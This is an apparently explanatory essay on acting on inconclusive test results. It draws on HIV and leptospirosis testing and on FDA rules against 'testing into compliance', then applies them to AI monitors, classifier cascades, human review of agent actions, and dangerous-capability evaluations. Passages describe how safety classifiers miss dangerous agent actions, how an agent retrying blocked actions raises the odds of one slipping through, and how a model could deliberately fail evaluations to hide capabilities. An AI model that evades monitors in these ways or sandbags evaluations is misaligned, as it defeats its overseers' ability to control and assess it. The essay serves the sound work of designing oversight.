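Asking the same judge several times is a poor way to find verdicts that would change after objections. Agreement among all nine models before any objections was a better predictor of these changes than one model's consistency, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.42. A developer could therefore have a judge abstain when other models disagree with it. This will miss cases in which all the models make the same mistake, and Saeed and colleagues cite research that found decision models and language-model judges making mistakes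 on the same items. It will also miss cases in which every judge lacks the same evidence. In those cases, it is safer to have a separate program check whether the necessary records exist, like the one in *AgentS4D*, than to rely on the judge to decide when to abstain.

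## Follow-up tests after an unclear result

When a judge abstains, someone can often run another test. Medical laboratories automate this step for some conditions with reflex tests. If the first test gives a specified result, the laboratory runs a second, different test, often on the same sample, so nobody has to remember to order it.

Repeating the same test is simpler, but it helps only if the first result was unclear by chance. *SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Rapid Tests* (Saluzzo, Mantegani and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 rapid tests for COVID-19 antibodies and repeated every indeterminate test once. All 11 still had indeterminate results, and the worst had 30 among 395 samples.

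### An HIV test in three steps

HIV testing in the United States uses a reflex test for conflicting results:

1. A screening test looks for antibodies to the virus and for p24, a viral protein that appears in the blood before the antibodies do. A negative result ends the testing.
2. If the screening test reacts, the laboratory runs a second test that detects antibodies only. A positive result confirms the infection.
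3. If the second test is negative or indeterminate, the laboratory looks for the virus's genetic material, RNA.

According to *Navigating false positive HIV test results*, laboratories report a conflict between the first two tests as indeterminate until the RNA test resolves it. A conflict can mean that the screening test reacted to something other than HIV, or that the infection is too recent for antibodies. Repeating the antibody test on the same blood could not distinguish these cases, because a recently infected person has no antibodies yet.

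*Detection of Acute HIV Infection in Two Evaluations* (Geren, Moore and colleagues, 2013) reports how this worked for 37,876 people at high risk of HIV. The screening test reacted for 654 of them. The second test confirmed infection in 555 of the 654 (85 percent) and left 99 people without a clear answer. The RNA test found the virus in 55 of the 99, and the researchers classified the other 44 as uninfected.

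Laboratories had previously misread some of these conflicting results as negative. That mistake is serious because people are especially infectious in the first weeks after infection. At a hospital in Phoenix, recently infected patients had a median of 3.6 million copies of viral RNA per millilitre of blood, compared with 27,000 for patients with established infections.

The share of conflicting test results that turn out to be infections varies widely. The table adds figures from a Korean study, *Evaluation of the Bio-Rad Geenius HIV 1/2 Confirmation Assay*, and from *Strengthening STD Screening Programs*, in which Ismail, Abunasser and colleagues (2026) tested archived samples from Qatar.

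| Study | Screening test reacted | Second test negative or indeterminate | RNA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 654 | 99 | 55 (56%) |
| Korea | 140 | 58 | 4 (7%) |
| Qatar | 80 | 42 | 2 (5%) |

A laboratory that reported every conflicting result as negative would have been wrong more than half the time in the American study and about one time in 20 in the Qatari study.

The RNA test does not settle every case either. In Qatar, the second test was indeterminate for 22 of the 42 samples. RNA testing showed that two of these came from recently infected people, but Ismail and colleagues left the other 20 unresolved. An RNA test can miss an infection that the body or a drug keeps under control, as it did for four people in the study whose antibodies confirmed that they had HIV. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult samples, so 20 out of 22 is a poor estimate of how often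 RNA testing leaves such cases unresolved in ordinary screening.

### A second sample for leptospirosis

Leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals, has a less automatic pathway. A rapid test shows a coloured band if the blood contains antibodies, and the result is indeterminate if the reader can't tell whether there is a band. Goris, Leeflang and colleagues (2013), in *Prospective Evaluation of Three Rapid Diagnostic Tests for Diagnosis of Human Leptospirosis*, compared such tests with slower laboratory methods in the Netherlands. Their counts for the first blood sample with one rapid test, Leptocheck-WB, give a full 3×2 table:

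| Rapid test | Leptospirosis | No leptospirosis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 56 |
| Indeterminate | 17 | 239 |
| Negative | 66 | 2,256 |

The rapid test gave a positive or negative result for 91 percent of patients. The laboratory methods then classified all 256 patients with indeterminate results, 17 as having the disease and 239 as not. The likelihood ratio of an indeterminate result was 0.99, so it was indeterminate in the strict sense. It left a patient's chance of having the disease at about 7 percent, whereas a negative result lowered it to 3 percent.

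Goris and colleagues advise doctors to send a second blood sample after an indeterminate result. For two of the three rapid tests they studied, among patients who had a second sample, about 28 percent of those with an indeterminate first result turned out to have leptospirosis, compared with 10 percent of those with a negative first result. These percentages are higher than the 7 and 3 percent above because doctors sent second samples for 87 percent of patients with the disease and only 13 percent of the others.

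The second sample is useful because antibodies usually become detectable 5 to 10 days after the illness begins, so the first sample may have been taken too early. With Leptocheck-WB, sensitivity was 55 percent on first samples and 80 percent for patients with two samples, but specificity fell from 98 to 93 percent. The researchers counted a patient as positive if either sample was positive, which gives a healthy patient two chances of a false alarm.

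Only 18 percent of all patients had a second sample. Goris and colleagues acknowledge that some people classified as healthy may therefore have had the disease. A reflex test on the original blood needs no second sample, but it cannot detect antibodies that have not yet formed.

### The accuracy of two tests in sequence

The accuracy of a two-stage pathway follows from the first test's 3×2 table and the second test's sensitivity and specificity. If only the unclear cases go on to the second test:

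pathway sensitivity = share of ill patients positive on the first test + (share of ill patients unclear × sensitivity of the second test)

pathway specificity = share of healthy patients negative on the first test + (share of healthy patients unclear × specificity of the second test)

In the bladder cancer study, 111 scans were inconclusive, 10 from patients with cancer and 101 from patients without it. Suppose all 111 patients have a second examination with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent (both figures are invented). It finds 9 of the 10 cancers and correctly rules out cancer in about 96 of the other 101 patients. Pathway sensitivity is then 139 of 148, or 94 percent, and specificity is 593 of 599, or 99 percent. Dropping the unclear scans gives almost the same figures, but with the second examination every patient gets an answer, and only 15 percent of patients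 need it.

The pathway still misses the eight cancers in patients whose scans were negative, because those patients never reach the second examination. For the leptospirosis test, even a perfect follow-up of indeterminate results would raise sensitivity only from 55 to 64 percent, because 66 of the 183 infected patients had a clear negative. Likewise, a company that sends a monitor's unclear cases to a better judge won't catch the monitor's confident mistakes. Checking a random sample of the monitor's "safe" verdicts would at least let the company estimate how common those mistakes are.

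### When both tests fail on the same cases

The formulas need the second test's accuracy on the cases that the first test found unclear. Published accuracy usually covers all cases, and the unclear ones may be harder for both tests. A small, flat tumour might be difficult to see on a scan and through a camera. The bladder example changes as follows if the second examination does worse on unclear cases:

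| Second test on the unclear cases | Pathway sensitivity | Pathway specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% | 94% | 99% |
| Sensitivity 70%, specificity 80% | 93% | 96% |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 50% | 91% | 91% |

A coin toss would do as well as the second test in the last row, even if that test were excellent on everyone else.

Tests can also share a fault that makes them give the same wrong result. *HIV serology false positivity among expatriates from Africa* describes 11 women in Oman with misleading HIV test results. Two screening tests reacted strongly to blood from nine of the ten women tested with both, and a third did so for all seven women it was used on. Another screening test was negative for eight of nine. Anyone who treated the first three tests as independent evidence would have been nearly certain that women without HIV were infected. *Spectrum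 of false positivity* similarly reports a case in which following the standard American pathway would have produced two wrong HIV diagnoses.

An AI system can have this weakness by design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, and a second stage reasons at length about what the first flags. Both stages read the same user messages and agent tool calls. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

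| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cleared about 95 percent of the false alarms but also about 11 percent of the dangerous actions that reached it. It can only overturn blocks, so its misses add to the first stage's. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague instruction such as "clean up the PR" as permission. A third reading of the same messages would probably repeat that mistake, whereas asking the user would settle whether the action was permitted.

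Giving a classifier new information can help when more reasoning doesn't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 12 percent of a set of synthetic attacks built by Apollo Research. After Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate fell to 7 percent.

### Testing into compliance

Repeating a test becomes misleading when the tester stops as soon as they get the result they want. Suppose an unsafe system passes a test 30 percent of the time. The chance that it fails three runs in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent, so it has a 66 percent chance of passing at least once. With ten runs, the chance of at least one pass is 97 percent.

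Suppose a safe system passes a test 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one passes 30 percent of the time. A single pass is then about three times as likely from the safe system. Three passes in three tries are about 32 times as likely, which is strong evidence of safety, but at least one pass in three tries is only about 1.5 times as likely, which is weak evidence. Readers can tell how strong the evidence is only if the evaluator reports all three runs.

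Rerunning unclear results until they give a verdict, whether good or bad, is less obviously wrong but can still mislead. Each rerun draws from the same mix of outcomes, so on average the evaluator gets the same figures as if they had dropped the unclear runs. If logs go missing more often for unsafe runs than for safe ones, the reported unsafe share is again too low.

Drug manufacturers face a similar temptation when a batch fails a laboratory test. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that some firms retested until they got a pass and then disregarded the failure. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls this practice "testing into compliance" and rejects it as unscientific. The guidance is not legally binding, but it sets out a procedure in detail:

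- The laboratory first looks for an error of its own, such as a spilled sample or a faulty instrument. It may invalidate the result only if it can document an event that could have caused it.
- If it finds a clear error, the retest replaces the original result, but the laboratory keeps the original data and records an explanation.
- If it finds no error, the original result stands beside the retests, and all of them count in the decision about the batch.
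- A written procedure sets the maximum number of retests in advance, and nobody may change the number in response to the results.

The FDA also warns against using an average to hide a failing result. If a drug must contain 90 to 110 percent of the stated amount, results of 89, 90 and 91 percent average 90, which is a pass. Results of 80, 85 and 105 percent also average 90. Averaging hides the fact that the first set tends to confirm a weak batch, while the second suggests an unreliable test.

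An investigation may neither confirm a bad result nor find its cause. In the FDA's example, a batch first measures 89.5 percent, then about 99 percent in each of seven retests. If everything else looks normal after a full investigation, the firm might release the batch, though the FDA tells it to err on the side of caution.

That example does not apply to AI agents, because their behaviour varies between runs. The seven retests used portions of one uniform sample, so they should all have measured the same thing, and the odd result was probably a mistake. With an agent, one unsafe run followed by seven safe ones may mean that the agent is unsafe about one time in eight. The FDA similarly says that outlier tests should not be used when the variation in the product is itself under study.

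### When to rerun an AI evaluation

Some AI benchmarks already have retry rules much like the FDA's. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests agents on electrical engineering problems. Its software retries a run only when the infrastructure fails, for example when a connection drops or a usage quota runs out. It never retries a poor or missing answer when the environment was working, because that would give the agent the best of several attempts. Each result records the number of attempts and why the earlier ones failed, and the benchmark reports scores with and without the retries.

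*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 coding agents on speeding up 32 scientific programs. If an infrastructure or model-provider failure stopped a run without a valid result, the researchers replaced it with a new run specified in advance, so they could not choose the best of several replacements. They kept the scores of runs that timed out or ran out of memory because of the agent.

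The provider's safety system stopped three runs while Claude Opus 5.5 was working, and these were the hardest to classify. The benchmark counts them as failures, which gives the agent a score of 59.4 percent, compared with 65.6 percent on its other 29 tasks. Counting them as failures makes sense for a user who needs a faster program and didn't get one, but like the cheating runs in METR's test, they are inconclusive as evidence of the model's skill.

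These rules suggest a different follow-up for each cause of an unclear result:

| Cause | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| A fault that the agent did not cause, such as a provider outage | Rerun, up to a number fixed in advance |
| A crash, timeout or malformed answer that the agent caused | Score the run as it stands |
| A complete record with a middling score | Look for a different kind of evidence |
| A fault of unknown cause | Investigate, and report results with and without any rerun |

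The last row needs the most care because an evaluator who dislikes a result will find it easy to suspect the infrastructure. One protection is to have someone who has not seen the result decide whether the fault justifies a rerun.

### Looking for different evidence

Rerunning a test does little to resolve a valid unclear result, particularly when a monitor has to judge what an agent has already done. Several other sources of evidence may help, but each can fail in the same cases as the first test, for its own reasons.

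| Follow-up | What it can add | When it may fail too |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger monitor | Better reasoning about the same log | The log omits the decisive event |
| Fuller records, such as backups | Events missing from the first log | The agent could alter both |
| Measurements inside the model | Signs that do not appear in its text | The case differs from those used to build the measurement |
| A human reader | Knowledge of the setting, and the chance to ask the user | The reader is tired or sees only the same log |

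A second test is possible only if the evidence it needs still exists. The FDA advises laboratories to take a first sample large enough for later testing. A model's internal activations are normally discarded during the run, so a developer who may need them later must save them or measure them while the model is running.

Google DeepMind has built a follow-up of this kind into a safeguard for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a system that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. An activation probe scores every request. The system treats requests that score below one threshold as harmless and those above a higher threshold as attacks. It sends the rest, about 8 percent, to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

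This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. Sending Flash eight percent of requests would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them if those requests were of average length, so either they were short or the eight percent and the fiftieth come from different settings. Sending Flash more requests than in the best setting made the results worse. A stronger judge can still be worse on some cases, and the probe was apparently more reliable than Flash when the probe's score was extreme.

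Flash alone had an overall error of 2.0 percent and the probe alone 2.6 percent. These averages weight false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so they are a poor measure of misses. Flash missed 9 percent of short, plain attack requests and 21 percent of those that another model had rewritten as stories. The probe missed 42 percent of the rewritten requests. Probes can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar input. An earlier design, trained only on short prompts, missed 10 percent of short attacks and 88 percent of attacks placed in very long prompts.

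Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar safeguard against requests for help with weapons. A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. Anthropic found that the probe and the classifier each detect things the other misses, which is what a follow-up test needs. The system increases computation by about 1 percent, compared with 23.7 percent for its predecessor, and it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of use. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 1,700 hours of trying to defeat it.

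*Exstill* (2026) notes that the stronger classifier in such systems receives only what the lightweight screen flags, so it matters how the system handles first-stage failures. *HydroJEV* (2026), which screens sensor data from water networks for attacks and faults, lets its fast model settle only harmless cases and sends the rest to a slower judge. If the fast model returns no answer, the system always reviews the case instead of treating it as harmless.

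### Twenty thousand reviews a day

A company can soon run out of people to review unclear results. If its agents take a million actions a day and the monitor's results are unclear for 2 percent of them, people have 20,000 cases to review each day. At three minutes per case, that takes 1,000 hours, or about 167 people reading for six hours each. If the company can review only 15,000 cases a day, the backlog grows by 5,000 a day and reaches ten days' work after a month.

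An automated second stage that settled 95 percent of the unclear cases would leave 1,000 a day, enough work for eight or nine reviewers. The company could also narrow the range of scores that counts as unclear, though this would force a verdict on more uncertain cases. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives an example with a cut-off of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 on either side sends only borderline scores, from 0.10 to 0.20, to the second stage. A margin of 0.15 sends everything from 0 to 0.30, and the second stage then takes up most of the running time.

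If the aim is only to report how many unclear actions were harmful, a random sample is enough. If reviewers examined 500 of the 20,000 and found 10 harmful, the company could estimate that about 400 were harmful that day, but this would not stop the other roughly 390.

People who review long queues may also catch few harmful actions. Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers and replacing one routine permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. If 200 of the 20,000 daily reviews concerned harmful actions, reviewers with a 13.6 percent refusal rate would catch about 27.

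The testers were working on a coding task in an artificial environment, and nobody had told them to look for danger. Trained reviewers with no other task should do better. The experiment also comes from a company that was arguing for its automatic classifier. Still, real users approve 97 percent of such requests, but they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval. People may think harder about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones, or the plans may just have more wrong with them.

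A company can test its reviewers in the same way, by planting known dangerous cases in the queue. The share they catch is the review's sensitivity, which the company needs when it uses the cost rule to choose which cases to send on.

### While an action waits

Holding an agent's action for review may delay other work, while a medical sample can wait in a refrigerator. If the action is hard to reverse, such as deleting a database, the system can hold it until the review is finished. If it is easy to undo, the agent can carry it out on a copy, or go ahead while the company keeps what it needs to reverse it. Holding an action can also be risky, for example when the action is an urgent security repair. Delay can also cause harm in HIV testing, where Geren and colleagues recommend another screening test in two to four weeks when no RNA test is available. A newly infected patient may infect others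 in the meantime.

When the classifier blocks an action by Anthropic's coding agent, the agent receives the reason and immediately looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over the approvals. If no person is available, the program stops.

This keeps reviews rare, but it also gives a dangerous action several chances to get through. If an agent tries three versions of the action, and the classifier has an independent 17 percent chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 43 percent. The real figure may be lower, because the classifier probably judges similar actions alike and the agent is told not to work around a block. A stricter limit could count attempts at the same goal and call a person after the second, even if harmless actions came in between.

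## Acting when danger is neither shown nor ruled out

An evaluation can be inconclusive even when every run in it produced a clear result. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model succeeds in at least 1 percent of attempts at a certain cyberattack. Testers run 50 attempts, and all fail. A model with a 1 percent success rate would fail all 50 attempts in about 60 percent of such tests, so the result doesn't rule out that rate.

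### Ruled in, ruled out or neither

What the developer can conclude depends on the threshold, which is the success rate at which the capability counts as dangerous, and on the confidence interval for the model's true success rate:

- If the whole interval lies above the threshold, the evaluation rules the capability in.
- If the whole interval lies below the threshold, the evaluation rules the capability out.
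- If the threshold lies inside the interval, the evaluation does neither.

The examples below use a threshold of 1 percent, and each limit holds with 95 percent confidence.

| Successes | Trials | Lower limit | Upper limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 5.8% | Neither |
| 3 | 50 | 1.7% | 14.8% | Ruled in |
| 0 | 299 | 0% | Just under 1% | Ruled out |
| 1 | 299 | 0.02% | 1.6% | Neither |

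When no attempt succeeds, the upper limit is the success rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of trials)

If 50 trials produce no successes, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate is 5.8 percent. Bringing the limit below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a success, and bringing it below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. If one success is allowed, the 1 percent threshold requires 473 trials.

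An evaluation of 50 trials can therefore rule this capability in, since three successes are enough, but it cannot rule the capability out, even if every trial fails. The testers could have calculated this before the first trial. With a threshold of 10 percent, 50 trials without a success would have been enough to rule it out, so "ruled out" means little unless the evaluator also states the threshold. Low thresholds make sense when an attacker can try many times. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of success on each of 500 attempts has about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

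### What it takes to show absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, turns such claims into a formal test. The test assumes that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, and the evaluator must collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluations were too small to show it.

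A small test also fails to clear many models that are below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 0.5 percent would complete 299 trials without a success only 22 percent of the time, and even a model with a rate of 0.1 percent would do so only 74 percent of the time. To clear the 0.1 percent model at least 95 percent of the time, the evaluator would need 628 trials and a rule that allows up to two successes.

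Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of trials with a sequential test. After each trial, the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the results so far are under a safe success rate and under the dangerous one. The evaluator stops when the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. Until then the result is inconclusive, and the evaluator runs another trial. They report that this needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. In the example with rates of 0.1 and 1 percent, the standard approximation gives an average of about 390 trials instead of 628. Stopping early is legitimate because the evaluator sets both limits in advance, unlike a drug firm that retests a batch until it passes.

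Testing several capabilities at once requires still more trials for each, because every test is another chance to declare a capability absent by mistake. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi discuss, divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten capabilities, each would need 528 clean trials instead of 299.

All these numbers depend on the trials being independent. Suppose the 299 trials were really 13 tasks attempted 23 times each, and that the model either can or cannot do a given task. The repeats would then add no information, so the evaluator would have only 13 independent observations. The upper limit for 13 clean trials is 21 percent.

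They also assume that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Refusals, small computing budgets and deliberate failure can all hide a capability. If a model deliberately failed half of the attempts it could have passed, an upper limit of 1 percent on its observed success rate would mean a limit of 2 percent on its true success rate. If it deliberately failed all of them, no number of trials would reveal its ability.

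Nobody knows how large this effect is for current models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from one automated audit, measurements inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The audit examined behaviour rather than dangerous skills, so it is not evidence that the model hid any such skills. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which an evaluator would need to know to correct a limit like those above.

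### A high score that settled nothing

Many thresholds are not success rates, so more trials cannot settle whether a model has crossed them. The influence-campaign test mentioned earlier has such a threshold. Anthropic classified Mythos 5.1's result on that test as inconclusive in September 2026.

The company's rules on manipulation have two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10 percent human oversight. It must also show interpersonal skills, such as building relationships, exploiting trust and changing people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

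Anthropic gave the model simulated social media platforms and tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results. The model had to run a campaign lasting several weeks while the simulation banned accounts and limited how often it could post. In one scenario it tried to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other to inflame divisions between groups in a country. The testers used versions of the models with reduced harmlessness training so that refusals would not hide their ability. They ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reported the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

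| Model, with reduced harmlessness training | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The scores for Mythos 5.1 fell within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company gave two reasons for not concluding that the model had reached it. First, the scores were at or near the simulation's maximum, so the test no longer clearly distinguishes between models near the threshold. Second, Tier 2 depends partly on effects that only people can experience, such as whether someone comes to trust the model or whether a change of belief lasts, and the targets in the simulation were played by other Claude models.

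Saturation alone is a fairly weak reason for doubt, because a score near the ceiling is still some evidence that the model has passed the threshold. But saturation does suggest that the scale is too coarse. In July, Anthropic described Opus 5 as well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation, yet Opus 5's polarization score is only 2.5 points lower than Mythos 5.1's.

The simulated targets are a better reason. A model has to meet every Tier 2 requirement, including being able to keep a campaign running, so a low score can rule Tier 2 out. No score on this test could show that a model meets Tier 2, because even a high score doesn't establish the effect on real people. This is the reverse of the 50-trial example. A study with consenting volunteers could measure trust and lasting changes of belief, though nobody could ethically run the voter suppression scenario on real voters.

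In response, Anthropic continued to improve its mitigations and worked on a more realistic evaluation. In its account of the test, it does not give a date for the new evaluation or mention any delay or new restriction resulting from the test. The company made Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, generally available. The fully trained versions of the model refused both tasks, which gives some protection as long as users cannot get around the refusal.

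### The precaution for Claude Opus 4

Sixteen months earlier, Anthropic had responded to a similar doubt by adding safeguards. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3. These were required for models that crossed a certain threshold, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that it also covers models "for which crossing the threshold has not been ruled out".

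This precaution was narrow, and most customers could use the model as before. Classifiers blocked answers that would help with such weapons, other classifiers searched past conversations for attempts to evade the block, and Anthropic manually vetted users who needed an exemption. It also paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of general methods of getting around the classifiers. In the same document, the company argued against reading its policy as requiring extremely restrictive measures whose drawbacks would be out of proportion to their benefits.

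Differences between the two cases may justify treating them differently. A biological weapon could kill far more people than an influence campaign, and a classifier can recognise a request for help with a nerve agent more easily than a single political post that is part of a deceptive campaign. The manipulation tiers also belong to a separate compliance framework with different rules. Even so, a result of "not ruled out" led to a specific action in 2025, while an "inconclusive" result led mainly to more research in 2026.

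### How company policies treat unclear results

Anthropic's main policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also changed between those two decisions. Earlier versions required the company to decide which safety level each model needed, so its reports discussed whether a test could rule a threshold in or out. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would put less emphasis on those terms. It must still state whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it now gives more weight to an overall judgment of risk. If it already has the necessary safeguards, it may analyse the threshold in less detail.

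In the same card, Anthropic reports that it found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It applied strong classifiers anyway, following the same default as for Opus 4. For novel weapons, part of the doubt was about what the threshold meant, which better evidence could not have resolved. Read literally, "significant help" would already have covered Mythos Preview and many other models. Anthropic instead interpreted the threshold as a major change in what attackers can do, comparable to gaining continuous access to a world-leading expert, and judged that the model had not reached it.

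Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* introduced the new approach in February 2026. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe. For sabotage by the AI itself, the argument may at first rest mainly on what the model cannot do. As risk becomes "harder to rule out", Anthropic expects the argument to draw on monitoring, restrictions on the model's access and evidence about its tendencies. Under this standard, an unclear capability test counts against the developer, who has to provide the missing assurance another way. But the standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting it regardless of what its competitors do.

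Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) allows for some doubt in its threshold for automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double the expected rate and it is "plausible" that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The company would have to determine that progress had doubled, but would not have to prove the cause.

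That determination can itself be inconclusive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI had sped up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. That range includes the policy's threshold of a doubling, but the two may not measure the same thing because, according to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold.

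A company can also resolve an unclear result by changing the threshold. Anthropic has released three more versions of the policy since April and lists version 3.4, in force since July 8, as current. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes changes to the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. An earlier review on Mowshowitz's blog, *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that version 3.3 made the novel-weapons threshold strictly harder to reach, although the system card described the revision as a clarification. A new threshold may well be better, but if a result was inconclusive under the old wording and negative under the new one, readers need to see both results, since the evidence has not changed.

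OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also acted on unclear results. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework set alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. Reaching one prompted further testing and work on safeguards, even if the company did not think the model had reached the critical level. These thresholds come close to a formal third outcome with its own follow-up. OpenAI's precaution had a more immediate effect on users, but it depended on a judgment about one product.

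The written frameworks leave companies a lot of room for such judgments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Such wording does not oblige a company to take any particular action after an inconclusive result. The wording also matters legally, because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

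The study scored companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents require. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so its score for Anthropic may no longer apply.

### Four possible defaults

When follow-up tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous, someone still has to choose a default action, and that choice determines who has the burden of proof. If an unclear result counts as dangerous, the developer has to show that the model is safe. Otherwise, regulators or critics, who usually have less access to the model, have to show that it is dangerous.

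**Treating a model as dangerous** makes most sense when the potential harm is severe and permanent and a mistaken precaution would do little harm. The decision on Opus 4 is an example. This rule also gives a developer a reason to run 299 trials instead of 50, because only the larger test can justify lifting the restriction.

One option is to **treat an unclear result as safe**. Unclear results are common, and most may have innocent causes. In the earlier example of 20,000 unclear actions a day, blocking all of them would stop about 19,600 harmless ones. If the company can repair the damage from the roughly 400 harmful ones, letting the actions continue could be the better choice.

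Competition is another argument for letting a model release go ahead. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument holds only if the developer that keeps going is more careful than those that would overtake it, and every developer can believe that about itself. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

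A restriction lowers the harm that a wrong decision could do, and a delay gives testers time to find better evidence. Before Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. It later gave the model only to selected partners for defensive security work. That second decision shows how a developer can restrict a model, but it was a response to hacking skills the tests had clearly shown, not to an inconclusive result. A delay is less useful if nobody has said what evidence would end it. Waiting a month for another run of a saturated test would not resolve the doubt.

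**Deciding on other evidence.** When one test is inconclusive, other evidence may still support a decision, and METR relied on such evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, and kept the previous model's biological safeguards. Unlike a yes-or-no threshold, a graded rating can reflect doubt. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

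The other evidence this approach relies on may be weak. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied partly on performance trends, which it called highly noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from its own staff, which it called inherently subjective. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the novel-weapons threshold but asks what higher score would have triggered it. A developer that set that score before running the tests would be less able to adjust its judgment to suit the release date.

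### Three decisions compared

The earlier cost rule can show which default suits which decision. Suppose a 5 percent chance of danger remains after all available tests. As before, the costs are invented, and blocking something that turns out to be dangerous has a cost of zero.

| | Cost if dangerous and not restricted | Cost of blocking if safe | What a restriction would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
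| An agent edits a document that keeps its old versions | 10 | 10 | Working on a copy, which costs 1 and prevents the harm |
| An agent deletes the last copy of a database | 1,000 | 10 | Locking the data away for 30 days, which costs 1 and reduces the harm to 10 |
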